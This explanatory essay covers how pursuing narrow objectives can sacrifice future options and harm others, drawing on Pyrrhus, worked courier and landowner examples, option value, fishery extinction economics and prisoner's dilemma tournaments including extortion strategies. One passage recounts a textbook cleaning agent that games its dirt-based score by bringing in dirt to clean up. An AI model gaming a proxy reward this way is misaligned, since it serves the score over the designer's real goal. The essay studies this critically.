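# How pursuing a narrow objective can cost future options and other people's welfare

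## What does it mean to win a contest and lose more than it was worth?

In 279 BC Pyrrhus, the king of Epirus in north-western Greece, beat a Roman army at Asculum in southern Italy. According to Plutarch's *Life of Pyrrhus* (21), he told a man who congratulated him that one more such victory would ruin him. He had lost much of the force he brought with him and almost all his generals, and he had nobody left to call up from home, while the Romans quickly replaced their losses.

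A success of this kind is now called a Pyrrhic victory, and it can happen outside war as well, wherever somebody pursues a narrow objective, meaning a measure of success that leaves out some of what matters. The measure usually applies to a local contest, which is a single match, battle, sale or decision judged only by its immediate result. Winning can leave the winner worse placed for whatever comes next, as it did Pyrrhus. It can also harm people who were never in the contest, and then the winner may have nothing to regret. Economists, psychologists and AI researchers have each studied parts of this, mostly using different terms, so a few terms need defining first.

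### Agents, objectives and horizons

An agent is anything that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of something, and it doesn't need a mind. *Agents Situated in Environments*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, applies the word to things ranging from a thermostat to society. A thermostat keeps a room pleasant by turning a heater on and off, but the preference for a pleasant room is its designer's.

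An objective is the measure by which an agent ranks outcomes, such as money earned or battles won. In reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, the designer writes the objective as a reward, a number the software receives after each step. The software learns to increase its total reward over time. The real goal is often hard to measure, so the designer uses a proxy, a measurable substitute. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) describe a cleaning agent scored on the amount of dirt it cleans up. A clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean it up. The designer wanted a clean floor but scored the dirt because weighing it is easier than determining how clean a floor is.

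An agent's horizon is how far ahead it considers results when it chooses. A dog that turns and runs when its owner calls is acting for a future reward, but probably not one a few months away. A person will work now for a holiday next year. *Agent Design Space*, another section of the same textbook, gives this example and uses "greedy" or "myopic" for an agent that looks only one step ahead.

A discount factor does similar work by degrees. It is a number between 0 and 1, usually written γ (gamma), that says how much a reward one step later is worth compared with one now. The agent then tries to make this sum as large as it can:

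R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the first reward, R₂ the second, and so on. When γ is 0.9, a payment of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one day later and as 8.1 if it comes two days later. When γ is 0, only the first payment counts.

An agent's options are the outcomes it can still bring about, which are different from its score so far. Pyrrhus won at Asculum but left with a poorer chance of beating Rome, since his Italian allies were also losing interest. He still had options elsewhere. Plutarch reports that men from Sicily came to offer him three cities, and that news arrived of a vacant throne in Macedonia. But the battle had done nothing to create these opportunities.

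Some of these agents are now computer programs built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model inside software that runs a loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task, the software turns the model's output into an action using its tools, and the outcome goes back to the model as new input. A model that only replies once to a prompt has no such loop, so it is not an agent in this sense. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) makes the same distinction and also excludes fixed scripts, because they do not revise their behaviour as observations change. Reid and colleagues use "plans" to mean that the agent's output resembles what a person would produce when planning, and they make no claim about understanding or intent.

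A language-model agent's objective comes partly from the user's instructions and partly from the rewards its developers used in training. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent gain in agents' skill to training on rewards that a program can verify. Such training suits software engineering, where errors surface quickly. It is much harder for a program to check for harm that appears months later or affects a stranger.

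### A courier with three routes

In an invented example, a courier has 20 days of work and three ways to reach her customers. She picks one on the first morning and keeps to it for as long as it lasts.

Route A crosses a meadow. She gains 10 a day from using it, and the neighbours lose 3 a day. Five crossings destroy the meadow and the path used by the other short routes, B and C, so from the sixth day she has only a road that gives her 6 a day. Route B gives her 8 a day and harms nobody. Route C gives her 9 a day, but the neighbours lose 3 a day. B and C do not wear out if she never uses A.

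| Route | The courier earns | The neighbours lose | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 × 10 + 15 × 6 = 140 | 5 × 3 = 15 | 125 |
| B | 20 × 8 = 160 | 0 | 160 |
| C | 20 × 9 = 180 | 20 × 3 = 60 | 120 |

A courier who counts only that day's pay will take A on the first morning because it looks best. She does well for five days, but on the sixth she has lost A, B and C as options all at once, and she finishes with 140 when she could have had 180.

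A courier who counts all 20 days takes C and gets 180, which by her own measure is the best anyone who keeps to one route can do. But the neighbours lose 60 instead of 15, and the total for everyone is the lowest of the three, lower even than with the short-sighted courier.

The courier stops choosing A once she looks seven days ahead. Over six days A brings in 56 and C brings in 54, but over seven days A brings in 62 and C brings in 63. If she instead weighs all 20 days with a discount factor, she switches from A to C when the factor rises above about 0.76. She doesn't choose B at any horizon or discount factor, because C pays her 1 more every day. A longer horizon therefore corrects the first fault but not the second, which it makes worse in this case.

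In the table's totals, a coin that a neighbour loses counts as much as a coin that the courier earns. Somebody could dispute that weighting, but B stays ahead as long as the neighbours' losses count for more than a third of their face value.

### Who bears the loss

The neighbours' loss is what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone the decision-maker does not count. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Pigou described how one person, while providing a paid service to a second, can help or harm third parties who cannot be made to pay for the help or get compensation for the harm. One of his examples, motor cars wearing out the surface of the roads, is close to the courier's trade. Helbling (2017), in *Externalities*, gives pollution as the standard bad externality and research as the standard good one, since research adds to knowledge that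 other firms can use.

Pigou's remedy was a tax equal to the harm. If the courier has to pay 3 for each crossing on A or C, her own takings become 125 on A, 160 on B and 120 on C, and she chooses B. With these numbers, the short-sighted courier also chooses B, because she compares 7, 8 and 6 on the first morning. But if A cost the neighbours only 1 a day, the taxed routes would pay 9, 8 and 6, and she would take A again and ruin the path as before. Making an agent pay for harm to others and making it look further ahead are therefore separate fixes.

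When a choice makes a person's own later choices worse, psychologists call the effect an intrapersonal externality, borrowing "externality" from economics. Stillwell and Tunney (2012), in *Individuals’ insight into intrapersonal externalities*, gave 49 students and university staff two buttons and a budget of 150 units per session. One button earned 10 points a press and the other earned 5. Each press used 1 unit, plus twice the share of the previous ten presses that had gone to the 10-point button. Anyone who kept pressing the 10-point button was soon using 3 units a press, so the session ended early. Pressing only that button earned 530 points, while pressing only the 5-point button earned 750.

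The best possible score was even higher, at 765, and required switching to the 10-point button near the end, when few presses remained to spoil. The courier could do the same if she were free to change routes. Taking C for fifteen days and then A for five would earn her 185, and the ruin of the path would come too late to affect her.

The ruined path would harm whoever had the job next. Pigou noticed that farm tenants near the end of a lease often take so much out of the land that the yield is markedly lower for some years afterwards. The tenant is not being short-sighted, because the poor harvests will belong to somebody else. A courier on a five-day contract is in the same position. She earns 50 from A and would earn 45 from C, so thinking ahead about her own pay gives her no reason to spare the meadow. The next courier is left with the road that pays 6. Whether the ruined path is a courier's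 own lost option or a harm to someone else therefore depends on who has the job on day six.

Who bears the loss also affects what outsiders may reasonably do about it. In *Point/Counterpoint*, a set of articles from Mannix, Dudley and colleagues (2015), Hunt Allcott and Cass Sunstein use "internalities" for costs that people impose on themselves by acting against their own best interest. Brian Mannix and Susan Dudley debate with them whether such costs alone can justify regulation, and warn against letting regulators control consumers for their own good. That warning has much less force when a courier's choice of route harms neighbours who had no say in it than when she squanders only her own routes.

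### Success by the agent's own measure

Neither courier has made a mistake in the ordinary sense. A courier who takes A because she thinks the meadow will last has made one, and the cure is to tell her about the five crossings. The short-sighted courier may know about them already. Day six lies outside what she counts, so the fact does not move her, and the courier on C may know to the coin what her neighbours are losing. Better information or quicker arithmetic would only make either of them more reliable at what she is already doing. (Matters are less tidy when nobody knows whether the meadow would grow back, since waiting to find out then has a value of its own.)

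A bad result does not prove an error either. Russell and Norvig judge an agent's choice by the success it could expect given what it had perceived. Their example is a pedestrian who crosses a quiet street and is killed by a door that falls off a passing airliner. The pedestrian had a good objective and chose sensibly, but was unlucky.

Error and a short horizon can be hard to tell apart from the outside. People in Stillwell and Tunney's first experiment averaged about 5,020 points over eight sessions, when perfect play would have earned 6,120, a gap that could look like impatience. They chose the 5-point button more often as the sessions went on, and those whose pay depended on their points did no better than those on a flat fee. Both findings fit the view that people play such games badly largely because they have not yet worked out the payoffs. If so, much of what looked like a narrow objective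 was error that decreased with practice.

Pyrrhus is an awkward case too, because to show that a narrow objective was at fault, one has to identify what he should have done instead. He won by the count of the dead, with 6,000 Romans killed against 3,505 of his own men, though the second figure comes from his own commentaries. Plutarch also cites another historian, Dionysius, who recorded no admitted Roman defeat. Pyrrhus's famous remark about the victory suggests that he understood quite well how damaging it was. Before the battle he had sent an envoy to negotiate peace, but the Romans refused to discuss it until he took his army out of Italy. If he was unwilling to leave, fighting may have been his best option, even if victory was ruinous.

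## How can the best move now shrink the choices left later?

The courier who takes route A on the first morning makes a greedy choice, the one with the highest immediate reward. A greedy choice is harmless when it doesn't affect later choices, as when a shopper buys the cheaper of two identical tins, but it can do harm when it determines which actions will still be possible.

Lost options are hardest to recover after an irreversible action, one after which nobody can restore some earlier situation. Examples include clearing an old forest and buying a machine that has only one use and no resale value. Looking further ahead helps, but economists pointed out in 1974 that it may not help enough if a person fixes all her later decisions today. She also has to allow for what she will learn in the meantime.

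### A site that its owner can develop only once

Suppose a landowner with a wild site plans for two periods. If she develops it now, she earns 6 in this period and 7 in the next, and the site can never be wild again. If she preserves it, she earns 4 now. In the next period she learns whether the wild site is worth 12 or 0, with equal chances, depending perhaps on whether a plant there yields a useful drug. She can then keep the site wild or develop it and earn 7. She has no rivals, and she gives both periods equal weight.

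A greedy owner looks only at the first period, sees that developing brings in 6 and preserving brings in 4, and develops. A more careful owner adds up both periods for each plan. Developing now brings in 13. Preserving the site throughout brings in 10, which is 4 plus the average of 12 and 0. Preserving it now and developing it later brings in 11. She also develops now, because that plan has the highest total.

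But she doesn't have to choose the second step yet. If the wild site turns out to be worth 12 she will keep it, and if it turns out to be worth nothing she will develop it for 7. Preserving it now is therefore worth

4 + ½ × 12 + ½ × 7 = 13.5

and that is more than 13.

| What the owner counts | Develop now | Preserve now | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| This period only | 6 | 4 | Develop |
| Both periods, choosing the second step today | 13 | 11 | Develop |
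| Both periods, choosing the second step after the news | 13 | 13.5 | Preserve |

The owner in the middle row looks ahead, but she mistakenly replaces an uncertain value with its average. Because the average of 6 is less than 7, she concludes that development will be the better use of the site next period, but half the time it will be worse by 5. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe this substitution as common in cost-benefit analysis, and as a mistake whenever a decision can wait until the uncertainty is gone.

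Preserving the site is worth 2.5 more to an owner who allows for the news (13.5) than to one who ignores it (11). Economists call this difference the quasi-option value. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), which showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can reduce the net benefits of an activity and justify restricting it. Claude Henry independently reached a similar result the same year and named it the irreversibility effect.

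Arrow and Fisher's correction works like a tax on development. An owner who ignores the news can still reach the right decision if she first subtracts 2.5 from the value of developing, since the resulting 10.5 is less than 11. An owner who has already worked out the 13.5 needs no correction, and adding 2.5 to it would count the same benefit twice.

A related measure from finance, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's option value, is the best an owner can do when she is free to wait minus the best she can do when she must decide now or never. For the landowner it is 13.5 minus 13, or 0.5. Fisher argued in 2000 that this measure was equivalent to the quasi-option value, but Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found flaws in his proof. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains that the quasi-option value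 is what learning is worth to somebody who has already decided to wait, while the Dixit-Pindyck value is the net gain from being able to wait. In the example they differ by 2, which is what the landowner gives up by waiting.

### What waiting costs

According to Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring it would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. The landowner earns 4 in the first period if she waits and 6 if she doesn't, so waiting costs her 2. The information is worth 2.5 to her, so she waits.

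If development paid 7 in the first period, waiting would cost 3, so she should build at once even though the quasi-option value would still be 2.5. The economist Myrick Freeman had confused this value, which is never negative, with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. Fisher and Hanemann explain the confusion. They add that Arrow and Fisher had said only that irreversibility lowers the benefits, which a decision-maker must still weigh against the costs, and had never opposed every irreversible action.

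Discounting makes waiting less attractive because the landowner gives up the 2 today for the 2.5 in the next period. With a discount factor of γ, she should wait only if 2.5γ is more than 2, or γ is above 0.8. Traeger works through a similar case with an investment that costs 1 and turns out to be worth either 4 or 0, with equal chances. Investing now gives an expected gain of 1. An investor who waits to learn what the investment is worth can avoid the failure and has an even chance of gaining 3 a period later. Waiting is therefore worth 1.5γ, which is more than 1 only if γ is above two thirds.

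Waiting can also do irreversible harm. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, discusses the argument that governments should delay action on global warming until the science improves. Delay would spare them from spending money they couldn't recover on controls they might not need, but they couldn't undo the warming that happened in the meantime either. A government that wants to keep its options open therefore has to compare two permanent losses, and it can't know in advance from the theory alone which is larger.

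### When the argument for waiting fails

Waiting is better for the landowner only because development is permanent and she expects to learn more. If she could restore the wild site at no cost, and the news would arrive whether or not she developed, she would do best to develop now. She would earn 6, and then either 12 from the restored site or 7 from the developed one, for an expected total of 15.5. If development were permanent but she expected no news, developing now would again be better, with an expected total of 13 compared with 11 for waiting.

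Most real cases fall between free restoration and no restoration. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way, and that irreversibility remains poorly defined. In the OECD chapter's example, a forest that grows back after farming may look just like the one people cleared, but its ecology is different. If restoring the site costs less than 4, the landowner should develop now and restore it if the good news comes. If it costs more, she should wait.

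Waiting also makes sense only if the news could change her decision. Suppose the wild site will turn out to be worth either 6.5 or 5.5. The average is still 6, but she would develop for 7 in both cases, so finding out is worth nothing. If the two values are 8 and 4, the news is worth 0.5, which is less than what she loses by waiting. If they are 12 and 0, it is worth 2.5. Wider uncertainty makes waiting more valuable here because she can leave the site wild if its value turns out to be high and develop it if not.

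In the example so far, she gets the information whether or not she builds. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, where only development produces the information. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. In such cases the prospect of learning strengthens the argument for some development. Fisher and Hanemann doubt that dependent learning is typical of environmental decisions, since biologists can usually study the medicinal properties of plants without anyone building on the land.

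Even when building is the only way to learn what the site is worth, a small trial may be enough. Suppose that developing a tenth of the site reveals the value of the rest, and that all payoffs scale with area. The developed tenth earns 1.3 over the two periods and the other nine tenths are worth 12.15, for a total of 13.45. This is more than the payoff from developing everything (13) or from leaving the whole site alone and learning nothing (11). The advantage is smaller if the trial has to be larger.

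Some irreversible actions also create options. A student who spends six years on a medical degree cannot get those years back, but she can now enter professions that were closed to her before. If the landowner's development included a road that gave her an even chance of a second-period use worth 15, with the ordinary 7 as a fallback, developing now would be worth 6 + ½ × 15 + ½ × 7 = 17. Keeping things as they are is therefore a poor substitute for working out which choices each action leaves and how good they are. (People can even gain by giving up options, for instance when they make a promise they cannot break.)

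Later theory has also narrowed the original claim. The owner in the example either develops or does not, but real owners can often choose how much to develop. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the earlier conclusions need modifying when the level of development can vary continuously. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but the prospect of learning does not guarantee a more cautious first step when decision-makers are very unwilling to accept less consumption in one period for more in another.

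### How much difference it makes in practice

The limited evidence on the size of quasi-option value is mixed. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Erwin Bulte and colleagues, who found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest. But uncertainty mattered considerably less than how to value the forest's benefits to people in other countries and how fast its value would rise as forests became scarcer.

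A survey about Clear Lake in Iowa, which the OECD chapter also describes, gave a much larger figure. Jay Corrigan and colleagues estimated how much compensation people would need in order to commit to cleaner water now instead of waiting a year to learn more about what it was worth to them. It came to more than 75% of what they were willing to pay on average. The survey had only 158 respondents and its questions were hypothetical, but the result illustrates that the value of waiting can count against an environmental project as well as for one.

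Firms seem to take some account of the value of keeping options open. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares Canadian copper mines' decisions to add capacity with the copper prices at which they should have done so in theory. The theory explained both the size and the timing of the investments well. However, the owner of an unstudied forest has nothing comparable to the copper price, which mine managers can check every day.

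### An owner who looks ahead and sells everything

None of this guarantees that a far-sighted owner will keep a resource. Consider a fish stock that is worth 100 and grows by 5% a year. Its only owner can catch 5 worth of fish every year for ever without shrinking the stock. If she discounts the future at 10% a year, that endless income is worth

5/1.1 + 5/1.1² + 5/1.1³ + … = 5/0.10 = 50

to her today. Catching and selling all the fish at once brings in 100. She could put that money into something that returns 10% and receive 10 a year, which is twice what the fish would give her. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, describes the same incentive to "mine" a slow-growing stock and invest the proceeds elsewhere.

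This owner has an infinite horizon, makes no arithmetic errors and is not unusually impatient. Her discount rate of 10% equals a discount factor of about 0.91, which is higher than the 0.8 at which the landowner starts to preserve her site. If the fish owner used a rate of 4%, the yearly catch would be worth 125 and she would keep the fish. The two choices are worth the same at 5%, the rate at which the stock grows.

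The mathematician Colin Clark made the general argument in 1973, in "The economics of overexploitation" and "Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species". A sole owner could maximise profit by hunting a species to extinction, and blue whales, which breed slowly, were a candidate. For this to happen in the simplest version of the argument, the discount rate must be higher than the fastest rate at which the population can grow, and the price of an animal must exceed the cost of catching it even when hardly any are left.

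The first condition refers to the fastest rate because a population's growth depends on its size. A standard model gives the yearly growth of a stock x as rx(1 − x/K), where K is the largest stock the waters can support and r is the growth rate when fish are scarce. If catching a fish costs the same at any stock size, the owner should leave one more in the water only as long as it adds to growth at a rate of at least δ, her discount rate. She therefore fishes the stock down to

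x = (K/2)(1 − δ/r).

With r at 20% and δ at 10%, she keeps a quarter of K. With r at 5% and δ unchanged, the formula gives a negative number, so no stock is worth keeping. A higher discount rate therefore reduces the stock well before it is high enough to eliminate it.

Clark's second condition protects many species. If a day at sea costs 100 and each fish sells for 10, a boat loses money once it catches fewer than 10 fish a day. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, made this point against a model by Vernon Smith in which slow growth alone could make extinction the best plan. Where fish are scattered over the ocean, catches fall as the stock falls, and some fish survive because nobody can catch them profitably. Fish that gather in shoals, such as the Peruvian anchovy, have less of this protection, because boats may still fill their nets when the stock is almost gone.

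But fishing may stay profitable until the stock is too small to recover. Some species have a minimum viable population, below which deaths outnumber births. Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, proved that when it is still profitable to fish below that minimum, and the stock starts only slightly above it, extinction is the most profitable plan even at a low discount rate. A stock that small grows so slowly that the owner would wait a very long time for a worthwhile catch. Cropper also found that a high discount rate does not always lead to extinction if the stock starts large and each additional fish caught in a year is worth less than the one before. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, had already shown how much the starting stock matters at high interest rates.

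Earlier overfishing can reduce a fish stock to the point where catching the remaining fish is more profitable than letting the stock recover. An owner who would have conserved a healthy stock may rationally destroy a depleted one she inherits, because conserving it would earn her less.

Researchers still dispute how often these conditions occur in real fisheries. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, argued that fears of private owners causing extinction are "regrettably, not baseless", and that privatisation should have limits. Kompas, Hilborn and Grafton, writing under the same title, challenged them on how harvesting costs respond to the size of the stock and on what slow growth implies. Both sides were discussing a single owner who controls the stock. When several people can fish the same waters, each also worries that somebody else will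 catch any fish left behind.

The owner who sells all the fish can no longer choose to keep them, but by her own measure she has gained, and she can spend the money on almost anything except that species. The loss falls on people who wanted the fish to survive but don't pay her for it. In the example, if the living stock is worth more than 5 a year to them, its total yield is more than 10 a year, and keeping it is better for everyone taken together. She will keep it only if somebody pays her the 5 a year she gives up by not selling, or stops her from selling.

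## How can a player win every match and still do badly?

The landowner with the wild site and the sole owner of the fish had no competitors. In a contest, each side's result depends on what the other does, so an agent that cares only about finishing ahead can beat everyone it meets and still end up with less than the players it beat.

In game theory, a payoff is what a player receives from a game, such as points, money or food. A relative payoff is a player's payoff minus a rival's. Winning 5 to 0 and winning 204 to 199 give the same relative payoff, but a player may be much better off with 204 points than with 5.

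### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. These are the usual payoffs, with hers first:

| | He cooperates | He defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| She defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If he cooperates, she gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for her either way, and the same goes for him, so both defect and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own, even though the outcome need not be good for anybody. Each player's choice has an externality, since defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 2 more points and the cooperator 3 fewer.

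The outcome changes when the same two players meet repeatedly. A strategy called tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round, then copies the other player's previous move. Suppose ten tit-for-tat players and ten players who always defect each play a 200-round match against each of the 19 others. A defector who meets a tit-for-tat player gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other 199, for a total of 204. The tit-for-tat player gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 199.

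| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a defector | Total from 19 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 600 to 600 | 199 to 204 | 9 × 600 + 10 × 199 = 7,390 |
| Constant defector | 204 to 199 | 200 to 200 | 10 × 204 + 9 × 200 = 3,840 |

Every defector wins ten matches and draws nine, and no tit-for-tat player wins any. But the defectors finish with little more than half as many points as the tit-for-tat players. A defector beats a tit-for-tat player by 204 points to 199. If both had cooperated, each would have scored 600, so the defector ends up 396 points worse off and its opponent 401.

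The result depends on how many rounds each match lasts. With one round, each defector scores 59 and each tit-for-tat player 27. The defectors still lead by 78 to 64 with two rounds, but trail by 97 to 101 with three. The result also depends on having more than one tit-for-tat player. A single tit-for-tat player among 19 defectors scores 3,781, while the defectors score 3,804 each. Two tit-for-tat players among 18 defectors would score 4,182 each, and the defectors 3,808.

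The defector himself loses options. After defecting in the first round, he can no longer score 3 or 5 in the next one, because tit-for-tat will retaliate. He can regain those options by cooperating once, giving up only 1 point, after which tit-for-tat cooperates again. Against an opponent who never forgives, the first defection would be irreversible.

If both players know that round 200 is the last, neither can be punished for defecting in it. A player facing tit-for-tat can defect in that round and score 602 instead of 600. If both expect a defection in round 200, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 199, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes. Other equilibria become possible if the players can't tell which round will be the last. Let w be the probability that another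 round follows, which works like a discount factor. A single defection against tit-for-tat gains 2 points now and loses 3 in the next round, if there is one, so it lowers the player's expected score when w is above two thirds.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited 14 researchers to submit computer programs for a prisoner's dilemma tournament. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Axelrod ranked them by total points. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504 points a match.

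Tit-for-tat won the tournament without winning a match. Because it defects only in response to a defection, it can't outscore its opponent, and it never loses by more than 5 points. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015), Rapoport, Seale and Colman counted each program's wins. The program with the most wins, 12, came 11th on points, with an average of 328. It beat tit-for-tat 285 to 280, but each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout. Across all 15 programs, the rank correlation between wins and points was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a larger tournament in 2004, with 223 programs and occasional random errors, it was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points.

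Rapoport and colleagues meant this as a criticism of Axelrod. Football leagues and chess tournaments rank players by results, not by goals scored or pieces taken, and by that criterion tit-for-tat comes last. They also found that most entrants seemed to have written their programs to win individual matches, even though the stated goal was to maximise points. The right measure depends on what points and wins stand for. If a point is a meal or a sum of money, a player with 600 has done better than one with 285, whoever won. If only the leader gets anything, as in an election, a player's score matters only relative to the others' scores.

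Another of their criticisms is harder to answer. They divided the 15 programs into three random groups of five and sent the three group winners to a final, still counting points. Over all 756,756 possible draws, tit-for-tat won only 11% of the finals, while another entry won 30%. But the eight programs that were never the first to defect won 99.7% of the finals between them. Tit-for-tat's own victory depended a good deal on the format, much more than the success of those eight programs as a group did.

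Axelrod ran a second tournament with 63 programs and match lengths that the entrants didn't know in advance, and tit-for-tat won again. The tournament code is lost, but the Fortran code for the entries survives. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the entries working and reran the event 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, a more elaborate relative of tit-for-tat, won 31%, so with different random numbers Axelrod might well have announced a different winner.

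Tit-for-tat did worse when Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1% chance of being reversed. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they take turns getting 5 and 0. Each then averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating. Over a very long match, further accidents make all four combinations of moves equally common, and the average falls to 2.25. Borufsen's program, which can end these cycles of retaliation, came tenth among the original entries, ahead of tit-for-tat.

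When 272 programs played without errors, Borufsen's was again the best of the originals, in 16th place. Most of the programs above it had learned to play through automated training. They cooperated strongly with one another but took advantage of weaker opponents, and Knight and colleagues list being "a little envious" among the habits that suit such a field. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, ran 195 strategies through thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in every setting. So trying to get ahead of an opponent can help, but it backfires when the opponent would have cooperated and can retaliate.

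### How to extort a fixed share

For three decades most people took Axelrod's results to mean that no simple strategy could force an opponent to accept an unfair split. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one can. Call a player's surplus whatever she averages per round above P, the payoff for mutual defection, which is 1 here. An extorter can make sure that, over a long match,

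s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P)

where s_X is her average payoff, s_Y is her opponent's, and χ (chi) is a number she chooses. Her share of the joint surplus is then χ/(1 + χ). With χ at 3 she gets three quarters of it, whatever he does.

She needs to remember only the last round. For χ = 3, one set of rules that works is this:

| Last round | Her surplus minus 3 × his | Chance that she cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
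| Both cooperated | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 22/26 |
| She cooperated, he defected | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 13/26 |
| She defected, he cooperated | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

Her chance of cooperating next is her last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection, plus the middle column divided by 26. In a long match she must switch from cooperating to defecting about as often as she switches back, so these adjustments have to average zero. Each adjustment is proportional to her surplus minus three times his, so that difference must average zero too. Press and Dyson proved the general result with determinants, a tool of matrix algebra, and named the family zero-determinant strategies. It includes tit-for-tat as the fair case, where χ is 1.

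Her opponent can do no better than cooperate in every round. When he does, she cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11, and she averages 3.73 points a round to his 1.91. If he always defects, they both average 1. Any change that raises his score raises hers three times as much, so a player who adjusts his play to earn more is led to cooperate, as she wants. But when he always cooperates, they earn a combined 5.64 a round, compared with 6 if she always cooperated too.

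A player who understands what is going on may refuse, hurting himself as well as her, in the hope that she will settle for less. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide some money and neither gets any if the other rejects the offer. Refusing is pointless if she won't change her strategy. But there is a limit to what she can demand, because as χ rises, her best average approaches 4.33 and his approaches 1, which leaves him with almost no reason to cooperate.

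Experiments with people have given conflicting results. In the first, by Christian Hilbe and colleagues, people cooperated only half as often with an extorter as with a generous zero-determinant strategy, and generosity earned more. *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2015) reports the opposite and suggests that Hilbe's subjects may have had too little time to learn that cooperating with an extorter earned them more.

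### Extorters in a population

An extorter does badly against another extorter. Neither ever cooperates after a round in which both defected, so once that happens, they keep defecting and each scores 1 per round. She does no better against tit-for-tat. Her rules make her surplus three times her opponent's, while tit-for-tat keeps the two surpluses equal, and both conditions can hold only if both surpluses are zero.

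She therefore depends on victims, and her success can leave her with fewer of them. Suppose ten extorters with χ = 3 and ten players who always cooperate all play one another. An extorter's average payoffs per round, added up over her 19 matches, come to 9 × 1 + 10 × 3.73 = 46.3, and a cooperator's come to 10 × 1.91 + 9 × 3 = 46.1. If one cooperator then copies the extorters, there are 11 extorters with 43.5 each and nine cooperators with 45 each. The extorters are now behind, even though they still win every match against a cooperator and the cooperators never retaliate.

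Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, studied a related strategy that holds its opponent's average at exactly 2. They matched it with Pavlov, which repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1. The controlling strategy averages 2.45 against Pavlov's 2, so it wins every match between them. But two players using the controlling strategy also hold each other to 2, while two Pavlov players get 3 each. In their model, where strategies spread according to their average payoff, Pavlov drives the controlling strategy to extinction whatever share of the population each starts with.

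However, the same strategy has a slight advantage over one very forgiving cooperator. It scores 2.125 against that cooperator, which scores 2.11 against itself. The advantage didn't last once the simulation also allowed random mutation, because descendants of the controlling strategy evolved towards the forgiving one. Adami and Hintze also found that controllers could survive if they recognised one another and cooperated among themselves, though they expected opponents to evolve ways around this.

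Press and Dyson's "evolutionary" opponent is one individual who adjusts his play, not a population in which successful strategies multiply. The difference matters when interpreting a tournament that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran in 2012. An extortionate strategy won many matches but scored low, while a generous one scored high despite winning few. In *On "Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent"* (2012), a discussion on the website Edge, Dyson assumed that wins are what count in evolution and concluded that defection prevails. In the usual models, however, a strategy's growth depends on its total payoff, and on that measure the generous strategy did better.

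Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, examined this in whole populations. A generous player accepts the larger share of any shortfall from full cooperation, so she never outscores an opponent. Yet in their simulations, populations that began with extorters evolved towards generous players. In a population of 100, when payoffs have only a weak effect on who spreads, generous players can resist replacement by any rival strategy at a rate better than chance only if their shortfall is less than about twice their opponents'.

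Extorters can succeed in very small populations. If there are only two players, the extorter only has to outscore her victim, because there is no one else to compare her with. In a larger population, two players who lose narrowly to her can earn more from playing each other than she earns from playing them.

### Two firms and their customers

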